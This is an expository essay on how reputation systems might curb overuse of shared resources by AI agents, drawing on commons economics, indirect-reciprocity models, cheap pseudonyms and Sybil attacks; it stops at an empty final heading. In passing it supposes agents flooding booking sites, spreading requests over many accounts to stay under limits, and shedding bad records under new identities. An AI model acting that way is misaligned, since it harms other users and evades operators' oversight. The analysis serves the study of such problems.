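# Reputation and the Tragedy of the Commons in Markets of AI Agents

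## Shared resources, reputation and markets of AI agents

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by users who each gain by taking more, although all of them lose when everyone does so. The standard examples are pastures and fisheries, but the problem can also arise among AI agents, which are software systems, built on AI models, that pursue goals and take actions such as buying or booking on someone's behalf. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that others could hold responsible for it. Agents with different principals use the same websites, computing capacity and appointment slots, and each principal may gain if its agent takes a little more than its share.

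Strangers who trade on sites such as eBay rely heavily on reputation, which is information about a party's past conduct that others use to decide how to treat it. Reputation is an obvious candidate for keeping AI agents honest too, but a marketplace rating records how a seller treated a buyer. Overuse of a shared resource harms people who took no part in the sale and are not asked to rate the seller.

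### From Lloyd's pasture to Hardin's essay

Aristotle remarked that people take least care of what they hold in common. In 1833 the economist William Forster Lloyd offered an explanation, which Simon Fairlie reprints in a history of enclosure for the campaigning magazine The Land (2009). Lloyd asked why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". He reasoned that a farmer who puts extra cattle into his own fully stocked field gains nothing, because they eat grass that his other animals would have eaten. On a common, the extra animals take most of their food from other people's cattle, so their owner gains overall.

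The economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, explained how open access eliminates the rent that a good fishing ground can yield, meaning the surplus of the catch's value over the cost of landing it. Let E be the total fishing effort, R(E) the value of the catch and c the cost of one unit of effort. A single owner would add boats until the last one added just as much value as it cost, where R′(E) = c. Where anyone may fish, newcomers expect to land the average catch and ignore the fish they take from others, so boats keep arriving until R(E)/E = c. The catch is then worth only what it cost to land, and no rent remains. Gordon wrote, "This is why fishermen are not wealthy," which the finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff (2021) quotes with approval in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*.

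The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) named the problem in *Tragedy of the Commons* and presented it as inescapable. A herdsman on an open pasture considers adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the –1 loss from overgrazing because the whole group shares the damage. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does every other herdsman. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He used the pasture to illustrate his main subject, population growth, and wanted to limit the freedom to have children. He also applied the argument to pollution, where users put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out.

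Hardin did not think appeals to conscience could solve the problem. People who heed them are at a disadvantage to those who ignore them, so in the long run such appeals eliminate the people who respond to them. He preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes, or parking meters that make a long stay expensive. Reputation differs from an appeal to conscience because it changes what a selfish user stands to gain, and from Hardin's examples of coercion because it can work without an authority to collect fines. Hardin later acknowledged that shame, which is closely related to reputation, can work in small groups. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an entry he wrote for Econlib's encyclopedia, he observed that the Hutterites, a religious people in the northwestern United States who hold goods in common, can use shame to regulate one another's behavior until a colony approaches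 150 members. Above that size, individuals begin to contribute less and ask for more. This evidence comes from one devout people living side by side, so it is a poor basis for assuming the same limit for software agents whose principals never meet.

Critics have since weakened Hardin's case that the tragedy is inevitable. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop argued in 1975 that economists had confused common property, which usually came with rules about who could use it and how much, with resources that anyone could use without limit. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had governed their own commons for generations. Hardin eventually conceded, in a passage that The Land quotes, that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. Karpoff objects on different grounds, arguing that the problem comes from the lack of exclusive rights and has little to do with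 crowding. In his account, two fishers racing each other to the best spot are enough to waste part of a fishery's value, and the value can disappear while the fish survive.

### Commons, public goods and social dilemmas

A commons here means a resource that many can use, that is hard to fence off, and that each use depletes. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, prefer the term "common-pool resource" because it distinguishes the resource from the rules people make for it. The same pasture, for example, can be open to everyone or belong to a village that allows each household a fixed number of animals.

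Like a commons, a public good such as public radio is hard to fence off, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. It is hard to fund because anyone can use it without contributing, and economists call people who do this free riders. People therefore tend to give too little to a public good, whereas they tend to take too much from a commons. In practice the two problems occur together, because the rules protecting a commons are themselves a public good, as Dietz and colleagues point out. Every herdsman benefits from a warden, including those who did not help pay for one.

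Overusing a commons and free riding on a public good are both social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if all do. The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two players, accomplices held by the police. Both get light sentences if they keep silent and long ones if they inform on each other. If only one informs, that prisoner gets a very light sentence or goes free, and the other gets the heaviest sentence. Each prisoner does better by informing, whatever the other does, so two self-interested prisoners both inform and get longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

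### Ten agents and one service

Ten AI agents share a service, such as a booking site, that slows down under load. An extra request gains its sender 3 units by finding a better deal, but the added delay takes 1 unit from each of the ten agents, including the sender. The sender has a net gain of 2, while the group has a net loss of 7. If all ten agents send an extra request, each gains 3 from its own request and loses 10 to the delays, a net loss of 7 per agent.

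Each agent does better by sending an extra request, whatever the other agents do. If k of the other nine send one, an agent that also sends one ends with 3 − (k + 1), or 2 − k, and an agent that holds back ends with −k.

| Other agents that send an extra request | Result for an agent that also sends one | Result for an agent that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

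Sending gives an agent 2 more than holding back in every row, but all ten agents would prefer that nobody sends (0 each) than that everybody does (−7 each). More generally, suppose a request gives its sender a benefit b and lowers the payoff of each of n users by c. Selfish agents send the request whenever b is greater than c, and it harms the group whenever b is less than nc. The dilemma occurs when b is between c and nc, as it is here, where 3 is between 1 and 10.

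The upper limit depends on how many agents share the service. With only two users, the same request would earn 3 and cost 2 in total, a net gain for the pair. With three users it breaks even, and with four or more it produces a net loss. Hardin made a similar point about waste, which did little harm on the frontier but becomes unbearable in a city. An agent's conduct is therefore hard to judge from a count of its requests, because whether they did any harm depends on how busy the service was at the time.

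The example has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but having more players changes what a victim can do. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, the victim knows who is responsible and can respond in kind. If one of the ten agents overuses the service and another retaliates with an extra request, the retaliation lowers the payoff of the culprit and of each of the eight bystanders by 1, and raises the retaliator's by a net 2. To everyone else, it looks exactly like more overuse. A punishment that affects only the culprit has to come from outside the shared service, for instance from other agents that refuse to do business with the culprit.

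Some commons are easier to sustain. Dietz and colleagues describe the economist C. Ford Runge's argument that villagers who depend on the same land for generations would often rather limit their own use if their neighbours do too. Such users mainly need assurance that their neighbours will do the same. The ten agents need more than this assurance, because each of them gains by sending even when it is certain that the other nine will hold back.

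### What agents in a market share

An agent market is a setting in which AI agents buy from, sell to or hire one another, or trade with people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that may check prices and make purchases for consumers, set prices for sellers, and bargain with other agents. Principals cannot spell out everything they want, and the trend is towards broad instructions, such as Hadfield and Koh's example of telling an agent to go and make a million dollars. Such an instruction gives the agent no reason to limit its use of a service that it shares with others.

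Some resources that agents share have limited capacity. Several agents may draw on one compute budget, a fixed allowance of processing that researchers have also used as the commons in experiments. A website may limit the number of requests it accepts per minute, so an agent that checks a price every second leaves fewer requests for other agents. An agent that reserves tables at five restaurants and cancels four an hour before dinner also holds tables that others could have booked.

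Most shared computing capacity, unlike a fishery, recovers as soon as use declines. It resembles broadcasting bandwidth, which Dietz and colleagues note becomes congested when too many people use it at once, but which overuse cannot permanently destroy. Gordon's analysis fits these resources better than Hardin's, because the likely loss is waste. Agents put more and more effort into competing for the same slots, until that effort consumes much of what the slots are worth.

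The ratings that a market relies on are a public good, because reading a rating does not use it up. Each honest rating is a small contribution that mostly benefits later customers. False ratings make the pool less reliable, and the damage remains after they stop. Agents that depend on reputation to protect what they share therefore depend on another shared resource, which they can also damage.

### The two jobs of reputation

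Reputation helps people decide whom to trust. A buyer choosing among ten repair services can pick one with a good record, and the record is useful even if none of the ten would ever change its behaviour. Reputation also gives sellers who expect future customers to see their conduct a reason to behave well, since misconduct would lose them business. Hadfield and Koh draw on game theory to argue that record-keeping can sustain cooperation because others can observe bad behaviour and punish it.

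Besides information, discipline through reputation requires future business worth protecting and someone who would mind losing it. For an AI agent, that is normally the principal, who can shut the agent down and start another. States have long registered births and companies, and credit agencies build on those registers, so a record stays attached to the person or firm it describes. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no equivalent yet, and that without sturdy records an agent may be able to erase or falsify its past. They are also wary of permanent records, because a permanent blacklist would punish an agent for an accidental breach and long histories can drive all the customers to a few established names.

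In the ten-agent example, the extra request nets its sender 2 and does a total of 9 in harm to the other nine agents. The prospect of losing more than 2 in future business would be enough to prevent it, provided that the sender's future partners hear about it. The reputational penalty can therefore be smaller than the harm, as long as it exceeds the sender's gain.

### Harm to a partner and harm to third parties

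Suppose an agent sells a market report for 9 and delivers nothing. One buyer knows it has lost 9 and who the seller is, and the marketplace invites it to leave a rating. An extra request to the shared service also does 9 worth of harm to others, but spreads it across nine agents, who lose 1 each. Each sees a slightly slower site, which could be due to a greedy agent, heavy traffic or a server fault. If finding out costs more than 1, any agent that investigates alone will spend more than it lost from the slowdown.

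Somebody therefore has to observe the overuse. Dietz and colleagues stress that some resources are much easier to measure than others: water behind a dam is easier to account for than water in a river, and forests are easier than wildlife. They also describe governments that took over forests and fisheries without enough staff to watch them, so local limits that had worked were lost and nothing replaced them. Operators of digital services can log every request, which makes use easier to measure, but they still have to identify who is responsible for it. An agent may spread its requests over several accounts, and a principal may run fifty agents that each stay just below the limit.

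Correctly attributing damage to an agent helps only if the attribution reaches the record that the agent's next partners consult, and if those partners care. Many will not. Dietz and colleagues point out that well-run markets for fish and timber are a major source of the incentive to overharvest, because the harvester sells the whole harvest at full value but bears only part of the damage. The customer who eats the fish has no complaint. Similarly, an agent that floods a booking site and secures the last table has served its principal well and may earn an excellent rating for it. A market reputation that covers only the parties to each sale can therefore reward conduct that degrades the commons.

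An operator that can measure use closely enough to keep a fair record may not need reputation, because it can charge for use instead, as in Hardin's example of parking meters. Any fee above 2 would stop the extra request, and a fee of 9 would make the sender bear the full cost to the others. Reputation is more useful where nobody can set such a price, such as when agents act across many sites or the resource is the pool of ratings itself, but in those cases no single log shows who did what.

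## Formal models of when reputation makes cooperation pay

Biologists and economists model the effect of reputation as indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. Direct reciprocity requires the same two parties to meet again, but indirect reciprocity works even between people who meet only once, provided that each person's next partner learns how they have behaved. The models can be used to calculate how reliably partners must receive this information, and they show that it must often include more than a count of good and bad deeds.

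### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) introduced a model that much later work builds on. Players meet in random pairs, and in each pair a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Each player has a public image score, which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. A player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Strategies therefore range from helping everyone, when k is very low, to helping no one, when k is very high. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

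In one simulation, 100 players with randomly chosen strategies could each give up a payoff of 0.1 to give another player 1. Each generation had 125 encounters, or 2.5 per player on average, so the same two players rarely met twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. By generation 166, every player had the strategy k = 0.

Nowak and Sigmund also worked out what happens when donors do not always know the recipient's score. Let q be the chance that they do, and suppose that they give strangers the benefit of the doubt. A player who never helps saves c each time it is the donor. When it is the recipient, a fraction q of donors recognise it and refuse, which costs it qb on average. If players are donors and recipients equally often, helping pays only when qb is greater than c, or

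q > c/b.

Donors need to know the recipient's score more than 10% of the time if help costs 0.1 and is worth 1, and more than 80% of the time if it costs 4 and is worth 5. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because players must also live long enough for a bad score to hurt them. For example, a player with only two encounters has a one in four chance of being the donor first and the recipient second, and a refusal can be punished only in that order.

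AI agents can look up a rating before every deal, so q may be close to 1 for how an agent treats its customers. But for overuse of a shared service, q is close to 0 until somebody traces the overuse to an agent and publishes the finding.

Cooperation did not last in longer simulations that allowed occasional random changes of strategy. When everybody helps, players who check scores do no better than players who help indiscriminately, so the indiscriminate helpers can spread by chance. Defectors, who never help, then exploit them until players who check scores take over again. Nowak and Sigmund found that cooperation was more robust when defectors tried to invade more often. A market that has gone a long time without cheating may therefore be more vulnerable to it than one that regularly catches a few cheats.

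### Standing and higher-order information

Image scoring has a flaw that also helps explain these cycles. Suppose Bob has refused to help several people, and Alice refuses to help Bob for that reason. Her score falls by one, just as it would if she had refused someone blameless. Carol, who sees only the score, may now refuse Alice. Alice would have done better to help Bob, so the rule discourages the refusals it depends on.

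In 1986, the economist Robert Sugden had already described an alternative called standing, in which observers also consider whom a player refused. The two rules treat a donor who starts with a good record as follows.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Helps someone in good standing | Score rises | Stays good |
| Refuses someone in good standing | Score falls | Becomes bad |
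| Refuses someone in bad standing | Score falls | Stays good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable. They treated a social norm as an assessment rule combined with an action rule. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) defines an assessment rule as how a community assigns reputations. An action rule is how people should then behave. They found eight successful norms, now called the leading eight. Under all eight, anyone who helps a good person gets a good reputation, and anyone who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation. A good person who refuses to help a bad person stays good, and a bad person can recover by helping a good person. The norms differ in other cases, such as how to judge a good person who helps a bad person. When errors are rare, all eight produce almost full cooperation.

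A first-order record contains only what a player did. Standing needs higher-order information, including the recipient's reputation, which depends in turn on how the recipient treated others, so the chain of relevant facts can be long. The leading eight also assume public assessment, in which everybody agrees on who is good. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) gives a full mathematical description of the stable norms under this assumption, including cases with errors and with punishments that reduce the punisher's own payoff. Disagreement is harder to handle. If Alice thinks Bob is bad and Carol thinks he is good, Carol will see Alice's justified refusal to help Bob as misconduct, so they will disagree about Alice too. A single marketplace can avoid this by publishing one verdict, but agents that trade across several marketplaces may see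 conflicting verdicts.

Simpler records are enough for some markets. In a survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gains g by cheating an honest partner and loses ℓ by dealing honestly with a cheat. With a first-order record, a good mark is worth the same whoever the partner was. It must be worth at least g, or players will cheat honest partners, and at most ℓ, or they will not punish cheats. If g is greater than ℓ, no value meets both conditions, and the only strict equilibrium (one in which any player who deviates does worse) is for everyone always to defect.

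The difficulty largely disappears if players can walk away from a deal instead of choosing between honesty and cheating. Nobody is tempted to walk away from a partner they expect to be honest, so observers do not need to know whether a refusal was justified. Marketplace buyers have this option, which may be why plain ratings can work there. Walking away helps less with a commons, because customers have no selfish reason to leave an overuser that treats them well.

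### Enforcement among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that self-interested players who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation without this information, even if each knows only their own experience. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and then defects against every later partner. Those partners do the same, so defection spreads and eventually reaches the player who first cheated, a process economists call contagion. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection needs at least ten rounds to spread through 1,000 players and at least twenty to spread through a million. The punishment therefore arrives later in a larger community, but the delay does not grow in proportion to the community's size.

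Under contagion, players punish the innocent along with the guilty, and a few players who always defect can make it useless. Wolitzky describes work with Takuo Sugaya in which each player has a small, fixed chance of always defecting. If players are anonymous and the population is large enough, average payoffs fall almost to the level of universal defection, however patient the other players are. Someone will defect anyway, so one more defection barely changes what anyone observes, and a rational player has little reason to cooperate. Similarly, if agents sharing a booking site expect some badly designed agent to overload it whatever they do, a policy of retaliating against slowdowns will not restrain them.

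Recognising partners is not enough to sustain cooperation when any two players meet only rarely. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that gossip can sustain it, if partners tell each other what they know about everyone else's standing. Kandori's other main result is that communities can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes when players carry labels that depend on their conduct, such as a reputation or a licence. Each player then needs to check only their current partner's label, but some person or system has to keep the labels accurate.

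### Deterrence in the ten-agent example

Each of the ten agents that share a booking service gains a net 2 from making an extra request, whatever the others do. Suppose the agents also trade with one another, and this trade is worth 6 a round to an agent in good standing. An agent caught overusing the service loses its trade from the next round onwards, but it can keep overusing the service. It then earns 2 a round, which is 4 less than the 6 a well-behaved agent earns.

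How much that matters depends on the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance that there will be another round. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ) expected future rounds. If p is the chance of detection, an extra request does not pay when

2 ≤ 4pδ/(1 − δ).

The left side is the immediate gain, and the right side is the expected loss of future income. An agent that plans to overuse the service every round until someone catches it faces the same condition.

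| Chance of detection, p | Lowest δ that deters overuse | Average number of rounds at that δ, including the present one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 5/6 | 6 |
| 1/100 | 50/51 | 51 |

Even patchy monitoring can sustain cooperation if agents expect to stay in the market for a while. At a detection rate of one in a hundred, they need to expect to stay for about fifty rounds. The calculation assumes an agent that is caught cannot return under a new identity.

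More generally, if trade is worth T a round and overuse is worth g, cooperation pays when g ≤ p(T − g)δ/(1 − δ). When T is no greater than g, no amount of patience or monitoring will deter overuse, because an agent that lost its trade could replace all of that income by overusing the service. This would be the case in the example if trade were worth only 2 a round. Reputation can then protect the commons only if the other agents can also shut culprits out of it.

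Overuse is easier to deter if the operator shuts culprits out. If the operator blocks only a culprit's extra requests, the culprit loses the full 6 a round, and the lowest δ falls from 1/3 to 1/4 when detection is certain. If the operator blocks the culprit from the service altogether, the culprit also loses the value of ordinary use. Suppose ordinary use is worth 4 a round and the agents don't trade with each other. A culprit who is caught then loses 4 a round, as before, so exclusion from the service deters overuse exactly as well as losing trade worth 6 did. However, such exclusion is difficult with a commons.

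False accusations also weaken deterrence, because good conduct no longer guarantees good standing. Suppose that each violation has a one in four chance of being detected and that each well-behaved agent has a one in twenty chance per round of being permanently excluded by mistake. The lowest δ that sustains cooperation then rises from 0.67 to 0.74. In a market that lasts for many rounds, permanent exclusion would also remove most of the honest agents, so a workable system needs appeals or a way to regain good standing.

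### Who bears the cost of refusing a culprit

The calculation assumes that every agent refuses to trade with a culprit. But the trade is presumably profitable for both sides, so an agent that refuses gives up its own share of the profit. It loses little if another seller offers almost the same terms, and a lot if the culprit is the best supplier. All ten agents share the benefit, which is a less crowded service. Price and colleagues (2002) make the general point that punishing free riders is itself a public good, so each potential punisher gains by leaving the job to others. Those who do are called second-order free riders.

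Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, proposed a way around that problem. In their model, members of a group first decide whether to pay a cost C towards a project that benefits all the others. Then, in each of a series of rounds, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can give that member a benefit b at a cost of c. "Shunners" contribute to the project and help only those in good standing. Anyone who did not contribute is in bad standing for life. Shunners punish non-contributors by refusing to help them, which costs the shunners nothing and saves them c. Milinski and colleagues had already found in the laboratory that the threat of losing such help can sustain contributions.

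Let n be the size of the group, w the chance of another round of mutual aid, and e the chance that a player fails to help by mistake. A group of Shunners can resist players who neither contribute nor help if

((n − 1)/n) × ((1 − e)/(1 − w)) × (b − c) × (1 − we) > C.

Panchanathan and Boyd illustrate the model with a group of 100 in which contributing lowers a member's payoff by 5, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. They set w to 0.95 and e to 0.05, which makes the left side about 17.9, well above 5. If w falls to 0.8, mutual aid lasts five rounds on average instead of twenty, the left side falls to about 4.5, and free riding gives a higher payoff than contributing.

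This condition does not include the project's benefit to the group, and the condition for deterring overuse does not include the harm to the other nine agents. Reputation can enforce any rule that people attach to it, including, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out, rules that leave the group worse off. An agent market that gave good standing to whoever completed the most bookings could reward overuse as effectively as a better rule would prevent it.

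In *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (2005), the political scientist James Fowler objected that Panchanathan and Boyd's model leaves out players who accept help in the later rounds without giving any. He argued that cooperation breaks down once such players enter the population. Under the model's rules, they would lose their good standing as soon as they refused someone who deserved help. The objection therefore seems most serious for a system that records how members treat the commons but not whether they help one another.

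For agent markets, a more basic difficulty is that refusing a profitable deal costs the punisher money, whereas refusing to help saves it money. A culprit can raise that cost by offering a discount. In the ten-agent example, suppose a culprit keeps its partners by giving them half of the 6 it earns from trade. It still earns 3 from trade and 2 from overuse, a total of 5, so getting caught costs it only 1 a round. The lowest δ that deters overuse then doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 when detection is certain, and rises from 2/3 to 8/9 when the chance of detection is one in four. Wolitzky describes a similar problem in a model of lending between friends, where a borrower who defaults can pay other friends to keep up their relationships.

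One remedy is for an agent that knowingly trades with a culprit to lose its own good standing. Refusing a culprit's discount then protects the agent's future trade. The rule is demanding because the market has to record who traded with whom and what each agent knew at the time, and one mistaken verdict can also make honest partners lose their standing.

Another option is to have a specialist punish offenders. Wolitzky describes a model, developed with Daron Acemoglu, in which an enforcer can punish people at a cost to itself. If all cooperation stopped after any offence, the enforcer would have no reason to punish, because there would be no cooperation left to protect. The enforcer is more effective when the others keep cooperating as long as it punishes offenders and stop if it doesn't. A marketplace operator that depends on fees could play this role if its customers would leave when it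 tolerated overuse. But an operator that earns a fee on every booking may prefer to keep an offender that books often.

Panchanathan and Boyd also found that a rule linking trade to the commons is hard to introduce gradually. In a population where people help one another but ignore contributions to the project, a few Shunners refuse to help non-contributors. Everyone else regards those refusals as unjustified and refuses to help the Shunners. Likewise, a lone agent that boycotts overusers may look like an unreliable trading partner. A platform could avoid this by changing the rule for all its members at once.

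### The CoopEval theorem

In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of how AI agents behave in social dilemmas, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about reputation. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium s\*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone (such as everyone defecting), and a combination of actions a that would make every player better off than s\* (such as everyone cooperating). Players meet new partners each round and can see their partners' full histories, those of their partners' past partners, and so on. If δ is high enough, rational players can achieve the payoffs of any such a in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where threats are credible because carrying them out would be in the players' interest.

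The proof uses a version of standing. Every player starts as "good". Players choose their part of a when all their partners are good, and their part of s\* when any partner is bad. A good player becomes bad permanently if it departs from a when all its partners were good. Departing gains a player at most M once, but from the next round on that player receives the lower payoff of s\*. The loss is δ/(1 − δ) times the difference between the payoffs from a and s\*, which exceeds M when δ is close enough to 1. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and cheating a cooperator pays 3. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/2.

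The threats are credible because s\* is an equilibrium. A player who expects a bad partner to defect does best by defecting too, and keeps its good label. But to label partners correctly, players need to know whether each past defection was justified, which can depend on events many rounds earlier and several partners away. Tewolde and colleagues therefore prove only a weaker result for players who see their partners' past rounds but not those of earlier partners, or who see only a limited number of recent rounds. Cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

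The theorem also covers games with more than two players, but its punishment is a poor fit for a commons. One bad player in a group makes everyone else in it defect. If the ten agents followed this rule on their booking service, a single culprit would cause all ten to overuse it, and each would lose 7 a round. The threat deters overuse whenever detection is certain and δ is at least 2/9, compared with 1/3 when culprits lose only their trade. But carrying it out would destroy the service for the nine agents that had done nothing wrong.

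Tewolde and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Universal defection remains subgame perfect, because an agent that cooperates while everyone else ignores its record lowers its own payoff and gets nothing in return. Agents with complete records and a high δ can therefore still defect. In CoopEval's experiments, reputation raised cooperation much less than the theorem allows.

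## Formal models of reputation when identities are cheap

In models of indirect reciprocity, a culprit's punishment is a bad record, which works only if the culprit has to keep that record. On the internet, a new account may cost nothing. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to distort a system, for instance by giving itself good ratings. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat both as basic threats in a textbook chapter on reputation systems.

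### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how much a community loses when its members can change names for free. In their model, players pair off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and when one player defects against a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can see what each identifier has done, but a player who takes a new identifier looks exactly like a newcomer.

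If identifiers are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating isn't worthwhile as long as players have at least an even chance of staying in the game for another round. If players take the wrong action by mistake with a small probability ε, the average payoff falls by no more than 2ε.

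This rule fails when identifiers are free, because a cheat can change its name and others will cooperate with it again. The community could instead punish everyone after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation, as with contagion. Temporary punishment also fails in a large community, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

Treating newcomers badly does deter cheating. Under the strategy that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", established players cooperate with one another but sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway. An established player who cheats must start again as a newcomer and face those defections again.

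Let d be the chance that a veteran who meets a newcomer collects dues. A cheat gains 1 and is still in the game next round with probability 1 − α. If it then meets a veteran, it loses 2 whenever the veteran collects. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 that it could have collected as a veteran. In a large population where mistakes are rare, cheating does not pay when

1 ≤ (1 − α) × d × [2(1 − α) + α].

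With α = 0.1, veterans must collect dues in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, a net loss of 1. Averaged over everyone, the loss per round is α/(2 − α), which is about 5% of what full cooperation would yield when α = 0.1 and 11% when α = 0.2. The loss from cheap identities is therefore greatest in markets with high turnover, which could include those where principals start agents for one job and then shut them down.

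Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and a small rate of error persists, no equilibrium does significantly better than one with a transfer from newcomers to veterans. Any equilibrium has to make a veteran's position worth more than a newcomer's, or veterans would cheat and return under new names. A transfer is the most efficient way to create that gap because veterans keep part of what newcomers lose. Restricting newcomers to small deals until they have built a record is less efficient, as is any scheme that just wastes their time. Requiring the transfer only after a round in which some veteran misbehaved would spare newcomers little, because in a large population that happens in nearly every round.

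Online communities had already adopted similar conventions. People trading cards for the game Magic required the partner without a reputation to send a card first. Some support groups became suspicious instead. After a hoaxer deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator verify their identities, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

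The dues in this model are modest because everyone sees every defection. Overuse of a commons is harder to trace, so the dues or fees for newcomers must be larger. In the ten-agent example, an extra request gains its sender 2. Suppose that an agent caught overusing the service can regain good standing in the next round by giving up K, either as a fee or as dues. If p is the chance of detection and δ the continuation probability, overuse is unprofitable when K is at least 2/(pδ). In a market that is likely to last, K must be a little over 2 when p is 1, 20 when p is 0.1, and 200 when p is 0.01. Every honest newcomer must also give up K, and 200 is more than an agent in good standing earns from 33 rounds of trade. Patience can make up for poor monitoring when exclusion is permanent, but here K must be at least 2/p even for the most patient agents.

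### Entry fees and one identifier per person

An entry fee is a more direct form of dues. It only transfers money, so in principle it costs the community nothing. But if the operator shares the fees among current players, some will stay just to collect them, and those who expect to leave soon will not recover what they paid. If the operator keeps the fees, they drive some people away.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who stay for ten rounds on average and differ in wealth. A fee of one unit costs a poor player 1 in payoff and a rich player only 0.01. A player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90% chance of staying in the game and needing a new identifier, so the fee must be at least 111 to deter the rich. Poor players would have to pay 111 to earn about 10, so they stay away. A fee low enough for the poor would cost a rich cheat less than 0.1. AI agents are likely to present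 the same difficulty, because a fee that deters a large firm may exclude an individual whose agent makes a few purchases a year.

Their preferred solution is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person only one permanent pseudonym for a given "arena", such as an auction site or a set of support groups. People may still use replaceable names, but others will defect against those who do, so anyone who wants to be trusted takes the permanent pseudonym. Newcomers no longer have to accept defection from others before they are trusted, and full cooperation is again an equilibrium.

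A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare it to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on the letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. The applicant removes the letter and shows it to other players as proof. The intermediary could still guess who owns a pseudonym if it appears soon after a request, so applicants should wait a random time before using their new pseudonyms.

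A wider arena lets a bad record follow its owner further, but it also lets others connect activities that the owner would rather keep separate. To protect a commons, the arena has to include both the shared service and the market in which a culprit trades, or the culprit's trading partners will never see the offence. For AI agents, the identifier also has to belong to the principal, because a principal can copy or replace an agent at will. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) go further in *Dissociative Identity*, arguing that AI agents cannot hold a reputation at all. Even if identifiers belong to principals, a principal could get several by borrowing other people's names or registering extra companies.

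### The Sybil attack

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether computers on a network could limit each participant to one identity without a central authority. Many networks protect data by storing it with several participants, on the assumption that they won't all be dishonest, but this protection fails if one participant is posing as all of them.

One defence is to give every applicant a task that uses up most of a participant's resources, such as a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but almost none to check. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants. A firm with fifty times the computing power of the smallest user could therefore hold fifty identities. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another and acquire as many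 identities as it likes.

Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. But if an applicant needs q vouchers, q colluding members can admit an unlimited number of false identities. If members test applicants at different times, even one attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, the attacker can obtain 100 identities. A network that can withstand 20% hostile identities could then withstand only 0.2% hostile participants.

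Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, are always possible except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions". Some systems depend on such an authority without acknowledging it. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so its security depended on the organisation that allocates those addresses, and a change in how addresses work could have undermined it.

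An authority that issues identities must check that each applicant is a different person, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gave no method for doing so. In practice somebody has to check by hand or face to face, which is slow and expensive. The authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities. Ford and Strauss suggested "pseudonym parties", in-person gatherings that would help give each person one online persona.

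A principal can also use false identities to harm a commons without affecting the ratings, by spreading its requests over many accounts that each stay within the per-account limit.

### Ratings anchored in trusted parties

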